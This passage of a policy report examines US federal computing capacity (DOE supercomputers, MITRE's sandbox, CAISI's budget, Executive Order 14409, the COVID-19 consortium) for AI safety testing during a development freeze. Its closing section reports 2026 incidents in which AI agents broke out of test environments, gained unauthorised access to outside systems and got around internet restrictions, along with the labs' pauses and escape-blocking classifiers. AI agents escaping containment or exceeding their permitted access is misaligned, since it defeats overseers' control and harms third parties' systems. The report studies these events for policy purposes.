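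This argument is much stronger for the research teams than for the students. In the sample classroom request that NAIRR's trainers use, each of 150 students gets 20 hours on half a GPU for a final project. That is a good introduction, but it won't teach anyone to split a trillion-parameter model across 16 chips. A team that has used 50,000 GPU-hours is far better prepared. NSF could make those teams more useful in an emergency by asking now which would switch to safety research, and by keeping their accounts on Vista and DeltaAI open after their projects end. They could then start work without the usual one to three weeks of setup.

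## US national laboratories and federal testing of frontier models

The Department of Energy has far more AI chips than NAIRR can offer. Each of its three largest supercomputers has over 25 times as many chips as the 1,360 H100-class GPUs on NAIRR's federally supported machines, and the department directs the laboratories that run them. But other agencies are in charge of testing frontier models. CAISI has the agreements with developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that breaks codes and protects military networks, decides which models need special treatment because of their hacking capabilities.

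### The machines now running

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* names Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora as the department's giant machines, and Venado as its latest machine with Nvidia chips. The table gives the approximate number of AI chips in each machine and the number of copies of Mistral Large 4 it could run if it did nothing else. Each chip in the three giant machines has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 12 of these chips hold as much as 16 of Isambard-AI's.

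| Machine | Laboratory | Main use | AI chips | Copies of Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | Open science | 64,000 (Intel) | 5,300 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California | Nuclear weapons | 44,500 (AMD) | 3,700 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Open science | 38,000 (AMD) | 3,100 |
| Venado | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Classified research | 2,560 (Nvidia) | 160 |

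The three largest machines are less convenient for testing than one would expect from these numbers, because they use AMD or Intel chips. A developer whose software runs on Nvidia chips would have to adapt it, and the testers would then have to check that the model still behaved as it did on the developer's machines. The chips in Frontier and Aurora also lack hardware for the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that many newer models use, so they would run such models more slowly than one would expect from their memory. Venado would need much less preparation because it has Nvidia GH200 chips, the same as Isambard-AI.

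### Who gets the time

About 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora goes to INCITE, an annual competition open to researchers from any country. A second programme serves the department's own priorities, and the laboratories' directors control the rest. A director could set aside a tenth of Frontier without cancelling any INCITE project. That would provide 3,800 chips, more than seven times the 512 at the top of the CAISI+ memo's range.

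El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons so that the government can maintain them without test explosions. A model's weights would be safer there than on a machine with thousands of outside users, because El Capitan's network is classified and its operators are used to secrecy. But it would also be the hardest machine to borrow, since the weapons programme would have to give up computing time.

The Department of Energy can reassign computing time more directly than the National Science Foundation can, because it pays for the machines and supervises the contractors that operate them. It reassigned time to Covid-19 research in 2020. Doing the same for AI safety research would still displace scientists who had planned a year's work around their awards of computing time.

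Scientific AI projects now compete for the same supercomputer time. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a flagship AI-for-science programme that unites 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's laboratories. The order creating it tells the department to combine its supercomputers with commercial cloud services in a single platform. This could help safety researchers, since a platform built to train and run large scientific models could run other models too. But the mission's purpose is scientific discovery, and a safety team asking for thousands of chips would compete with a presidential priority.

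### Solstice, Equinox and the other planned machines

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would build two machines for Argonne with Oracle and the Department of Energy. Solstice is planned to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Equinox 10,000, according to Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity*. Nvidia expected Equinox to open in the first half of 2026. Neither machine should be counted as compute the government could use today, because an announced date doesn't prove that a machine is running.

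A standard Blackwell chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so eight chips could run one copy of Mistral Large 4. Equinox could run 1,250 copies at once and Solstice 12,500. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, Solstice could also complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months, whereas Equinox would need 21 months.

It is unclear how much of either machine the government would control. Fierce Network names Oracle as a partner but does not report who owns the chips or how computing time is divided. It also reports that two AMD machines for Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, represent $1 billion of private and public investment, but does not break down that figure.

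If Oracle kept half of Equinox for its own customers, the government would still have 5,000 GPUs, plenty for testing several models at once. In a freeze, though, the department would need a contractual right to take over Oracle's half, or at least to inspect what customers were running on it. Otherwise, customers could use a machine on federal land to train the kind of model that the freeze prohibited.

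The rest of the planned capacity is spread over several years. AMD expected Lux to open in 2026. Los Alamos is due to get two Nvidia machines, Mission and Vision, and to start running classified work on the new hardware in 2027. Discovery should reach Oak Ridge in 2028 and open to users in 2029.

### Testbeds at seven laboratories

The department also has smaller systems for trying out new hardware and software. Seven laboratories have AI testbeds, which range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. Many of the testbeds contain unusual chips, such as Cerebras's wafer-sized processors or Intel's Loihi, which imitates neurons. These chips help engineers decide what to buy next, but they would be a poor choice for running a developer's closed model because the model would first have to be rewritten for them.

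The Department of Energy says that laboratory teams red-team AI models on its testbeds, and that several other agencies can use both the testbeds and the department's larger computers. The laboratories and agencies work together on risks from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and on risks to public safety, the economy and society. Some systems handle classified data, so testers could use them for questions about nuclear weapons design.

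This is the clearest public evidence that government testers already use the department's computers, but the description does not specify any tested model, partner agency or amount of computing time. It also refers to the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025, so the arrangements may have changed since.

The laboratories can supply expertise as well as computers. Testing whether a model helps with bomb design requires people who know which answers are correct, and few of them work outside the weapons laboratories. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security for this reason.

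### A dedicated cluster of 248 GPUs

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, has a cluster about the size that the CAISI+ memo recommends. According to MITRE (2026), its Federal AI Sandbox in Ashburn, Virginia, has 248 H100s and 9 petabytes of storage, and has been running since late 2024. All of MITRE's federal sponsors can use it.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the whole sandbox has just under 20 terabytes. It could run 15 copies of Mistral Large 4 at 16 chips each. It could also fine-tune every weight of that model, but this takes 16.8 terabytes and would occupy nearly the whole sandbox. A model of 3 trillion parameters would be too large to fully fine-tune there.

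The cost was $20 million, according to the headline of a Boston Globe story that MITRE links to, or about $81,000 per GPU. The chip alone costs roughly $30,000, and the rest presumably went on servers, networking and storage. At the same rate, 512 GPUs would cost $41 million, about four times CAISI's current annual allocation.

MITRE's first uses for the sandbox include weather modelling, benefits systems, aviation language and image analysis. The sandbox also supports cybersecurity work, but MITRE doesn't list tests of unreleased frontier models. CAISI could probably ask for time on it, because its parent agency, NIST, has long sponsored a MITRE research centre on cybersecurity.

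Security would limit what CAISI could do there. The sandbox is approved for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. That would be enough for most tests of open-weight models but not for the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, and a developer might judge its security too weak for the weights of an unreleased model.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

OpenAI has placed a frontier model on Venado, a computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory announced in January 2025 that it would install the company's latest reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* names Microsoft as a partner and describes the model as a shared resource for researchers at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence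 Livermore and Sandia.

The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network and had OpenAI's o3 running on it by 28 August 2025, seven months after the announcement. The model runs on Venado's own GPUs, so a copy of its weights must be on the machine.

The installation of o3 on Venado was intended more for scientists than for testers. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists studies of ageing plutonium and of safeguards against biological threats among Venado's tasks, and describes the model as a way to speed up national security research. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, so the installation did not let the government examine the model's capabilities before release. The laboratory had worked with OpenAI on safety and on assessing the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but it describes those as earlier projects.

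The published accounts omit the contract's most important terms: its price, its length, and whether laboratory staff may inspect the weights, fine-tune the model or record its internal activity. OpenAI and Microsoft may have supplied the model inside locked software that only answers questions, which would give the scientists the same black-box access as any other customer, but on a more secure machine.

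Even so, Venado weakens the objection that developers would never let a closed model's weights leave their own data centres. OpenAI allowed this for a weapons laboratory with a classified network, and the government wanted the model for work that OpenAI was glad to support. A developer might be much less willing if the government wanted the weights to find faults that could delay a release.

Venado also has enough chips for testing, since setting aside 512 of its 2,560 GPUs would take a fifth of the machine. If a strict freeze stopped OpenAI's own service, the copy of its model at Los Alamos could keep running, provided the contract allowed it. Researchers would have a model from 2025, which might still be useful for developing methods but could be a poor guide to how the newest systems behave.

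### CAISI's money and machines

CAISI doesn't have a budget to match. Its $10 million for 2026 was part of $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026). The Associated Press gave the same annual figure after the new fiscal year began in October.

The president's 2027 request of $27 million for CAISI consists of an $11 million base and a $16 million increase. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by NIST's budget office, gives $28 million instead. The extra million seems to come from counting a general adjustment to NIST's AI budget as part of CAISI's increase, since the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists that adjustment separately.

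Very little of the increase would go to hardware. NIST is requesting 34 new positions, including five scientists for AI evaluations and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. The request has no line for computing and adds $1.8 million for equipment. That would buy about 60 H100s without servers, or 23 at the sandbox's full cost per GPU, which is enough to run one copy of Mistral Large 4.

CAISI could rent GPUs instead. The request also adds $2.1 million for services from outside government and $1.9 million for communications and utilities. If CAISI spent those sums and the equipment money entirely on renting GPUs at $2.50 an hour, it could keep about 270 running all year, but it would need much of the money for other things.

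The Institute for Progress estimated that all of CAISI's tasks would cost $84 million and that a limited version would cost $26 million, almost exactly what the president requested. The limited version could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The White House prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, so the request didn't account for the jump in hacking ability that led to the new federal tests.

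A small budget can pay for many tests because the five developers with agreements run their closed models on their own machines. An outside partner can also do some of the work. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI and ran about 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. At $20 per million tokens, a complete run would cost $24 if the model wrote 2,000 tokens for each of the benchmark's 600 questions.

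NIST (2026) lists four types of CAISI evaluation: general capabilities, national security risks, rapid assessments of Chinese models, and the resistance of AI agents to attack. It doesn't identify the computers used for them. CAISI presumably uses an API for most closed models and rents or borrows GPUs for open-weight ones, so we can infer little about the size of its own machines from its total of more than 40 evaluations.

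### Fewer published results

CAISI has also lost some of its independence. After reports that the administration had ordered it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI continue its work and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Two months earlier, NIST had asked Congress for $5 million for research and publishing evaluations. It promised eight published reports in 2027 if it received the money and four if it did not.

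In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which carried a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might give the testers more influence, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether politics had affected a test result, especially if the center publishes nothing.

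In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a separate testing process on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting other officials.

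Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, such as banks or power grid operators. They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order bars using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models.

The NSA can still run its benchmark on any model it can access. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of this testing. The NSA could download an open-weight model or buy access to a released one, but it would need the developer's help to test an unreleased closed model.

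The administration has used stronger measures outside this framework. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model therefore know that refusing may have consequences.

The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy protects the test questions and keeps criminals from learning how to repeat a successful attack. But the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. The outside assessors the Federation proposes could check the results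 while keeping the questions secret.

### What a 30-day window requires

The order doesn't define "access". It mentions protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, which would make sense for either API access or a copy of the weights. The two require very different amounts of government computing.

With API access, the hardware and token costs are modest. AISI's cyber suite could use 17.75 billion tokens, or about 410,000 a minute over 30 days. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, the suite would cost about $3,600, and testing 20 times as extensive would cost $71,000. Newer models may cost several times more, but the total would still not be large for a federal agency.

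The benchmark is classified, so the NSA can't send it to an ordinary commercial server. The developer could put the model in one of the cloud regions that Amazon and Microsoft run for classified government work. Otherwise, the government would need the weights on a secure machine of its own.

If the NSA used 512 GPUs for each model, to run many attempts at once and also fine-tune the model, a 30-day window would take about 369,000 GPU-hours and cost $920,000 at $2.50 an hour. Five developers each submitting three models a year would need 15 windows, or 450 days in total, so some would have to overlap. Running two such clusters all year would cost $22 million, more than twice CAISI's allocation, not including the cost of a secure building.

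Those GPUs would stand idle for part of the year, because developers often release models within days of each other. Sharing a larger machine would be more efficient. Venado could run five tests of this size at once, if the national security research on it could wait.

Expert time may be a tighter limit than computing time. Earlier drafts of the order provided 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A government can make up for losing two-thirds of that time by using three times as many chips, but it can't speed up its experts in the same way. The Institute for Progress notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was faulty. They may then need to redesign the test and run it again.

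Installing a model on Venado took seven months, including time spent moving the whole machine to a classified network. A second model from the same company should take far less time. But if a government began negotiating over security and adapting software on the first day of a 30-day window, it could easily still have no working model by the last. It would therefore need standing agreements and a prepared machine before any developer submitted a model.

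### Whether anyone has paid for it

The order provides no new money. It takes effect "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the Congressional Research Service concludes that it relies on existing funds and does not make clear what resources the benchmark will have. The Treasury, one of the lead agencies, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the order also creates.

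The president's 2027 budget would cut about $707 million from another lead agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks (Government Executive, 2026). According to the Institute for Progress, the agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

The NSA may not need extra money. Its budget and computers are secret, and it probably already has large computers for breaking codes, so the lack of published funding isn't evidence that it lacks GPUs. But without published figures, Congress and the public can't easily check whether the tests use enough tokens to measure a model's full ability, which matters because AISI's results changed so much with the token budget.

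The Department of Energy has the largest known federal supercomputers, but the order doesn't name it among the agencies that are to design the tests. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued three days later, directs the energy secretary to work with the defence secretary, intelligence officials and industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could include joint testing and research, but the instruction is about protecting AI systems and doesn't guarantee access to Frontier or Venado.

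The three agencies could agree among themselves without waiting for a new supercomputer. The department could reserve part of Venado, the NSA could supply the classified benchmark, and CAISI could contribute its relationships with developers and its tests for biological and chemical risks. The developers' consent would be harder to get. A contract like OpenAI's would have to let testers fine-tune the model, study its internals and, in a freeze, keep the weights beyond the 30 days.

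## How computing power has been called up in past emergencies

In March 2020, the US government, companies and universities pooled much of the country's supercomputing in about a week, although agreements to use government machines can take months to negotiate. Their COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave virus researchers free use of the machines, and officials later planned a permanent reserve along the same lines. The consortium is the only large precedent for calling up computing power in an emergency. But it relied on companies being eager to help and on research that didn't need to be secret. In an AI emergency, companies might be less willing and the research might have to be secret.

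### Setting up the consortium

At the start of March 2020, agencies and companies were separately offering computing power to virus researchers. NSF invited them to use its supercomputers, for example, and Google offered $20 million in cloud credits. Dario Gil, the head of IBM's research division, wanted to combine such offers into one pool. Over the weekend of 14 March, a colleague discussed the idea with the Department of Energy's laboratories, which at the time ran the world's two most powerful supercomputers. On 17 March Gil took the idea to Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer, who assigned a White House official to help set up the pool.

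*The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account of what followed. By the end of that week, IBM and the government had recruited Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and two universities. The members accepted a simple statement of intent rather than signing formal legal agreements. Each would provide computing and expertise free of charge, at its own risk, without liability to the others and without trying to influence or restrict them.

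President Trump announced the consortium on 22 March. The first team applied two days later, and the first project started on 26 March, nine days after Gil approached the White House.

The founding members offered over 300 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a quadrillion, or 10^15, operations per second). Within several months the consortium had 43 members and over 600 petaflops. Operators of scientific supercomputers usually count 64-bit operations, which are more precise and much slower than those counted in AI exaFLOPS, so the two units aren't comparable. The consortium's machines had over 50,000 GPUs. El Capitan has slightly fewer AI chips today but can do nearly three times as many 64-bit operations per second as the consortium could.

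The virus projects presumably used only part of the 600 petaflops. The organisers lacked good data on usage because they had no time to connect the members' machines to a shared accounting system.

### From proposal to machine

Researchers applied through XSEDE, an NSF programme that allocated time on scientific supercomputers and already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. They had to explain how their project could help the COVID-19 response, why it needed a supercomputer and how much computing it would take. They also had to show that their method was feasible and that they had experience with such machines.

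A committee of scientists judged each proposal's merit and passed the good ones to a second committee, which included representatives of the members that provided computers. The second committee matched each project to a machine, and researchers could request a particular one. The researchers then signed the machine operator's usual agreement and received accounts. Operators gave the virus projects priority and typically finished this last step within a day or two, faster than the organisers had expected.

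The consortium received 50 proposals by 15 April and 100 by 9 May. It eventually reviewed more than 200 and supported over 115 projects. An ordinary NAIRR application, by comparison, can take more than three months.

Brase and colleagues attribute much of this speed to NSF's existing application system. If they had needed to write the software and recruit staff who knew how to run a competition for computing time, they could hardly have opened within a week. NSF has since replaced XSEDE with ACCESS, so it still has people and software to handle applications.

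### What the projects produced

By the end of 2021 the projects had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other results. A team at the University of Tennessee used the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge and Google's cloud to predict which compounds would act against the virus. Laboratory tests then identified three approved drugs that made live virus less infectious, and two of the compounds had entered clinical trials by the time the organisers wrote their account. Researchers at Duke University simulated the air flow in a ventilator shared by patients with different lung resistance, and used the results to apply for emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration. A team at the University of California, San Diego, published forecasts of deaths and the need for hospital beds in each Californian county.

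Brase and colleagues nevertheless describe the consortium's direct, near-term impact on the pandemic as "mixed". The projects did more for basic knowledge of the virus than for patients. Medical teams had less experience with supercomputers, could not easily get or use patient data, and lacked connections to the front-line response. As organisers, Brase and colleagues had reason to present the work favourably, so their assessment is probably not too harsh. The consortium's experience suggests that a government can provide a lot of computing power within days and still be slow to get useful results if researchers lack the data or practical links they need.

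### What it cost

The consortium's members charged researchers nothing, but the shift to pandemic research delayed other scientific projects and may have harmed long-term competitiveness, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the government's blueprint for a permanent successor. The shift also added significantly to the workload of the staff involved. The senior people from IBM, government agencies and laboratories who ran the consortium from day to day already had other jobs.

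The consortium also depended on its members' goodwill. They had made no binding commitments, so any of them could presumably have left at any time. The risk was small in the spring of 2020, when every member wanted the pandemic to end and could expect good publicity for helping.

The lack of formal agreements also meant that the consortium could support only open, publishable work, so a company developing a drug couldn't use the machines and keep its results private. Brase and colleagues think this probably made the consortium less effective, particularly in developing treatments.

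### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

The blueprint, published in October 2021, was meant to replace this improvisation with agreements made in advance. In it, the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates federal research policy, proposed a coalition of providers from government, universities, non-profits and companies that would lend computing, software, data and experts in a crisis.

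The council compared the reserve with the Merchant Marine, the fleet of civilian ships and crews that the US military can call on in wartime. The ships carry ordinary cargo in peacetime, and under the blueprint, supercomputers would similarly do ordinary science until an emergency. Scientific American's *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, an opinion article, instead compares the reserve with the government's emergency stock of oil. The comparison with ships is more accurate, because unused computing time can't be stored for later as oil can.

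A small programme office would recruit the providers, sign agreements with them and hold at least one exercise a year. It would also write the criteria for activating the reserve and standing it down. When a crisis met the criteria, the office would start the approval process, and a separate federal body would oversee activation. The office could also ask that body to activate the reserve for a crisis that nobody had planned for, which would matter for an AI emergency because it might not resemble any prepared scenario.

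The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and a shared software platform another $2 million. Spare capacity would cost more. The council thought that agencies would need about 20% more computing than they otherwise would. They could use the extra machines for their normal work, but would have to release a much larger share of their systems and staff in an emergency. At the Department of Energy's usual spending on a supercomputing facility, 20% more would cost $80 million to $120 million. Adding 20% to a machine the size of Venado would provide enough computing for a testing cluster.

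It was less clear who would join. The council had asked the public for ideas and received seven responses. One came from the consortium's own executive committee and another from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft sent none of their own. Their donations in 2020 are therefore weak evidence of whether they would sign a standing commitment.

### The exercise of August 2024

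The reserve was still only a plan in August 2024, when the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, held a one-day tabletop exercise. Twenty experts, mostly from government agencies and national laboratories, talked through what they would do in an imagined crisis (Cohen and Patel, 2024, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*).

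The experts worked through two disaster scenarios. In one, liquefied natural gas leaked into Chesapeake Bay on an unprecedented scale. In the other, Mount Rainier erupted in Washington State, and the experts considered the situation one week and six months later. For each disaster, they listed the resources their agencies could offer, who might use them, the criteria for choosing between requests, and the legal authorities that would allow an agency to act.

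They concluded that missing authorities would be a major obstacle and that the government should settle them before a crisis. Agencies can solve technical problems fairly quickly if they put in enough effort. But getting permission to share a computer with another agency can take months, even during an emergency, and may require a new law or an order from the president. The participants' notes show how much the rules differ:

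| Agency | What participants noted about access |
|---|---|
| NASA | Needs emergency authority to admit people who aren't already in its systems |
| National Institutes of Health | Needs emergency authority to give people access to restricted data |
| Department of Defense | Can admit only users with security clearances |
| National Science Foundation | Needs no authority because it doesn't own the computers |

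NSF would still need the agreement of the universities that own the machines. Another participant wanted authority to move emergency work ahead of other jobs. UKRI already has that authority for projects on Isambard-AI.

In 2020, agencies opened their machines within days. The agencies that led the consortium could do this because they already gave outside scientists time for open research, so they mainly had to change who went first. Even then, Brase and colleagues wished they'd had authorisations in place for the government's supercomputers. An emergency that involved secret data, or agencies that don't normally admit outsiders, would depend much more on new permissions.

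The participants also didn't settle how serious a crisis should be before the government activated the reserve, or who would decide. They agreed that its use shouldn't be limited to crises on the scale of COVID-19. Activating it for every Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) emergency would be too often, because over a dozen are in effect at a time.

The exercise provides limited evidence. Only six participants completed the institute's advance questionnaire, and the organisers deliberately excluded private companies. The finding on authorities is still fairly credible because the participants were describing their own agencies' rules, but the exercise is much weaker evidence of what companies would agree to.

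### Whether the pilot office still operates

The reserve has a pilot office within the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal research on computing. NITRD says the office aims to build up standby resources and approve access to them in advance. Its members include the Departments of Defense and Energy, NSF and the National Institutes of Health.

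The office's only listed activity since the exercise is a workshop held on 4 and 5 March 2025. *Enhancing national security and resilience through computational decision support* (Parashar, Arthur and colleagues, 2025) reports on the workshop, where researchers, officials and industry experts discussed how computers could help people make difficult decisions in emergencies. Manish Parashar had helped to set up the consortium in 2020 and to write the blueprint. The workshop was supposed to provide resources for the reserve, but the SCI Institute, a computing institute at the University of Utah, still said the reserve "will be" created.

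It is unclear whether the office still operates. NITRD has published news as recently as April 2026, but none of it concerns the reserve's work. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) also omits the reserve from its list of research priorities, though this is weak evidence because the list covers broad fields and could easily leave out an office that costs a few million dollars. The programme's main coordination office was still running in May 2026, according to NITRD, so the pilot office may continue inside it. But a government facing an emergency now should not expect the reserve to have signed agreements or machines ready to use.

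The government might have to improvise again, with some of the same people. Kratsios, who took up IBM's proposal in 2020, now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

### Using the same approach in an AI emergency

Neither scenario in the exercise involved AI. The blueprint lists pandemics, wildfires, chemical spills and endangered space missions among its examples of emergencies, and machine learning as one of the tools for responding to them. The proposal to use the reserve for an AI crisis comes from the Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ memo, and no agency has tested it.

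The consortium's procedure would work well for research on open-weight models. In 2020 a team typically had its own simulation software and needed only a computer to run it. A safety team could likewise download an open-weight model, write a short proposal and start work as soon as it had an account. The reviewers would need different expertise, but the two committees and the application system could stay much the same.

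Research on a closed model also needs the weights, and the consortium had no procedure for obtaining something a company owned. The closest parallel is patient data, which hospitals held and had good reasons to restrict even when a supercomputer was available. The projects that depended on such data were among the least successful, though nobody doubted that the research was worthwhile.

The blueprint proposes ways to give researchers secure access to proprietary datasets in a crisis. The government could try to extend these to model weights by agreeing with each developer in advance on where a copy would be kept, who could use it and when they would have to delete it. Developers would probably be harder to persuade than hospitals, because a developer whose model leaked could lose its main commercial advantage, and other people could misuse the model.

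In 2020 Google and Microsoft donated computing power and had no stake in the results of most projects, but a freeze would restrict their own AI business. They might still cooperate, especially if they had supported the freeze, but the government couldn't safely assume so. Laws that compel companies to provide capacity could partly make up for a lack of goodwill, though engineers working under an order might be less helpful than volunteers.

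If the government copied the consortium's matching committee, developers that donated computing would have the same conflict of interest as they do on NAIRR's committee. Their representatives could favour research likely to show that the freeze was unnecessary. The government could avoid this by letting companies give technical advice but leaving decisions to people with no ties to them.

It could also rely mainly on public machines. These were already important in 2020, when Summit alone could reach about 200 petaflops, a third of the consortium's eventual total, and today's are far larger. The companies' engineers would be harder to replace, since they know how to run their models efficiently and how the models behave when something goes wrong.

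Security would slow the work. Operators could admit a new user within a day or two in 2020 partly because the research was open, and a spy who copied it would have gained little. A closed model's weights need isolated machines and vetted staff, which take much longer to prepare. The Department of Defense has computers restricted to people with clearances, but many academic safety researchers lack clearances and couldn't get them quickly. The government could clear some of these researchers in advance and let the rest work on open-weight models elsewhere.

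The rule that results must be publishable would also be a problem. Some safety research identifies ways to bypass a model's safeguards or bring out dangerous skills, and publishing it in full could help attackers. In the blueprint, the council similarly judged that the consortium's restriction to fundamental research would be inadequate for cybersecurity and many defence uses, and it wanted the reserve to cover sensitive work as well.

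Calling up computing power for an AI emergency may be more contentious than for a natural disaster. When the consortium formed, the government already accepted that there was a pandemic. But a government might freeze AI development to prevent harm that hasn't yet happened, while some officials and companies dispute the danger. Participants in the exercise pointed to the Stafford Act, under which FEMA can assign other agencies' resources after a presidential declaration. But the act is mainly for helping states and towns deal with disasters, and it is uncertain how well it would fit a precautionary freeze. The freeze order itself would be a simpler trigger if it named the machines and directed their operators to make room for safety research.

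That order would also need to specify how the emergency use ends. The consortium wound down as fewer people applied. In a freeze, demand might grow, because researchers would have a rare chance to catch up and private developers might have little other work for their safety teams. Climate scientists and physicists who accepted a delay of a few months would object more strongly to one of two years. The participants in the exercise recommended telling each project at the start that support was temporary, and some wanted a planned route from emergency access to normal funding. The government could limit the share of each machine used for safety research and set a date for reviewing that limit.

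## How much compute safety research would need in a freeze

A programme of 300 safety researchers would need roughly 13 million GPU-hours a year, or about a quarter of what Isambard-AI could provide running continuously. If AI agents did most of the research, the total could be ten times as high. Both estimates assume that researchers would still be allowed to train and run models during the freeze, which would depend on how the government worded the order.

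### What a freeze could cover

The narrowest freeze would stop only new training runs above a certain size, and would hardly affect safety researchers. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, about half of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, the main data-poisoning experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues would have used about a fortieth of it. Fine-tuning every weight of Mistral Large 4 on ten million tokens would use less than a hundred-thousandth.

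Companies could still improve their models below that limit, though, by training finished models further, which can add a lot of skill for much less compute than the original training. To prevent this, a government might ban all training. Researchers then couldn't fine-tune a model to study a fault, or train small models for experiments. Taken literally, the ban would even stop them from training a probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 405B, although a simple probe for one layer has only about 16,000 weights.

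The widest freeze would also stop companies from running their existing models. A government might want this if it feared those models, for example because AI agents had broken out of their test environments. Researchers would lose access to the closed models they study and the ones they use to write code, produce training text and grade answers.

| Type of safety research | Ban on large training runs | Ban on all training | Ban on training and running models |
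|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a finished model's internals | Continues | Mostly continues | Stops |
| Fine-tuning models to show or repair a fault | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Training small models from scratch | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Using AI agents as researchers | Continues | Agents can run but can't train anything | Stops |

The last two columns apply if the order makes no exception for safety research and covers open-weight models. If the ban applied only to the companies' own services, researchers could still run open-weight models on public machines.

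### What continued during the pauses of 2026

AI companies paused parts of their own work several times in 2026, and each time they had to decide what to exempt. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

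OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, and meanwhile used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check the new safeguards. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI said that safety and alignment work would move first, so some of that work had presumably been waiting too.

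Anthropic's pause directly stopped safety testing. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after someone left internet access open in a third-party test environment. The company then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, but paused its internal cyber evaluations only briefly.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the staff in the meantime built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, searched transcripts of recent evaluations for earlier escapes, and moved high-risk tests to more isolated machines. Anthropic also paused for several weeks its riskier RL environments (the simulated tasks it trains models on) while it built similar protection for them.

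OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Taken literally, the pause would have stopped most safety research on those models, including tests that ask a model to break into a simulated network, since those are evaluations with tool use.

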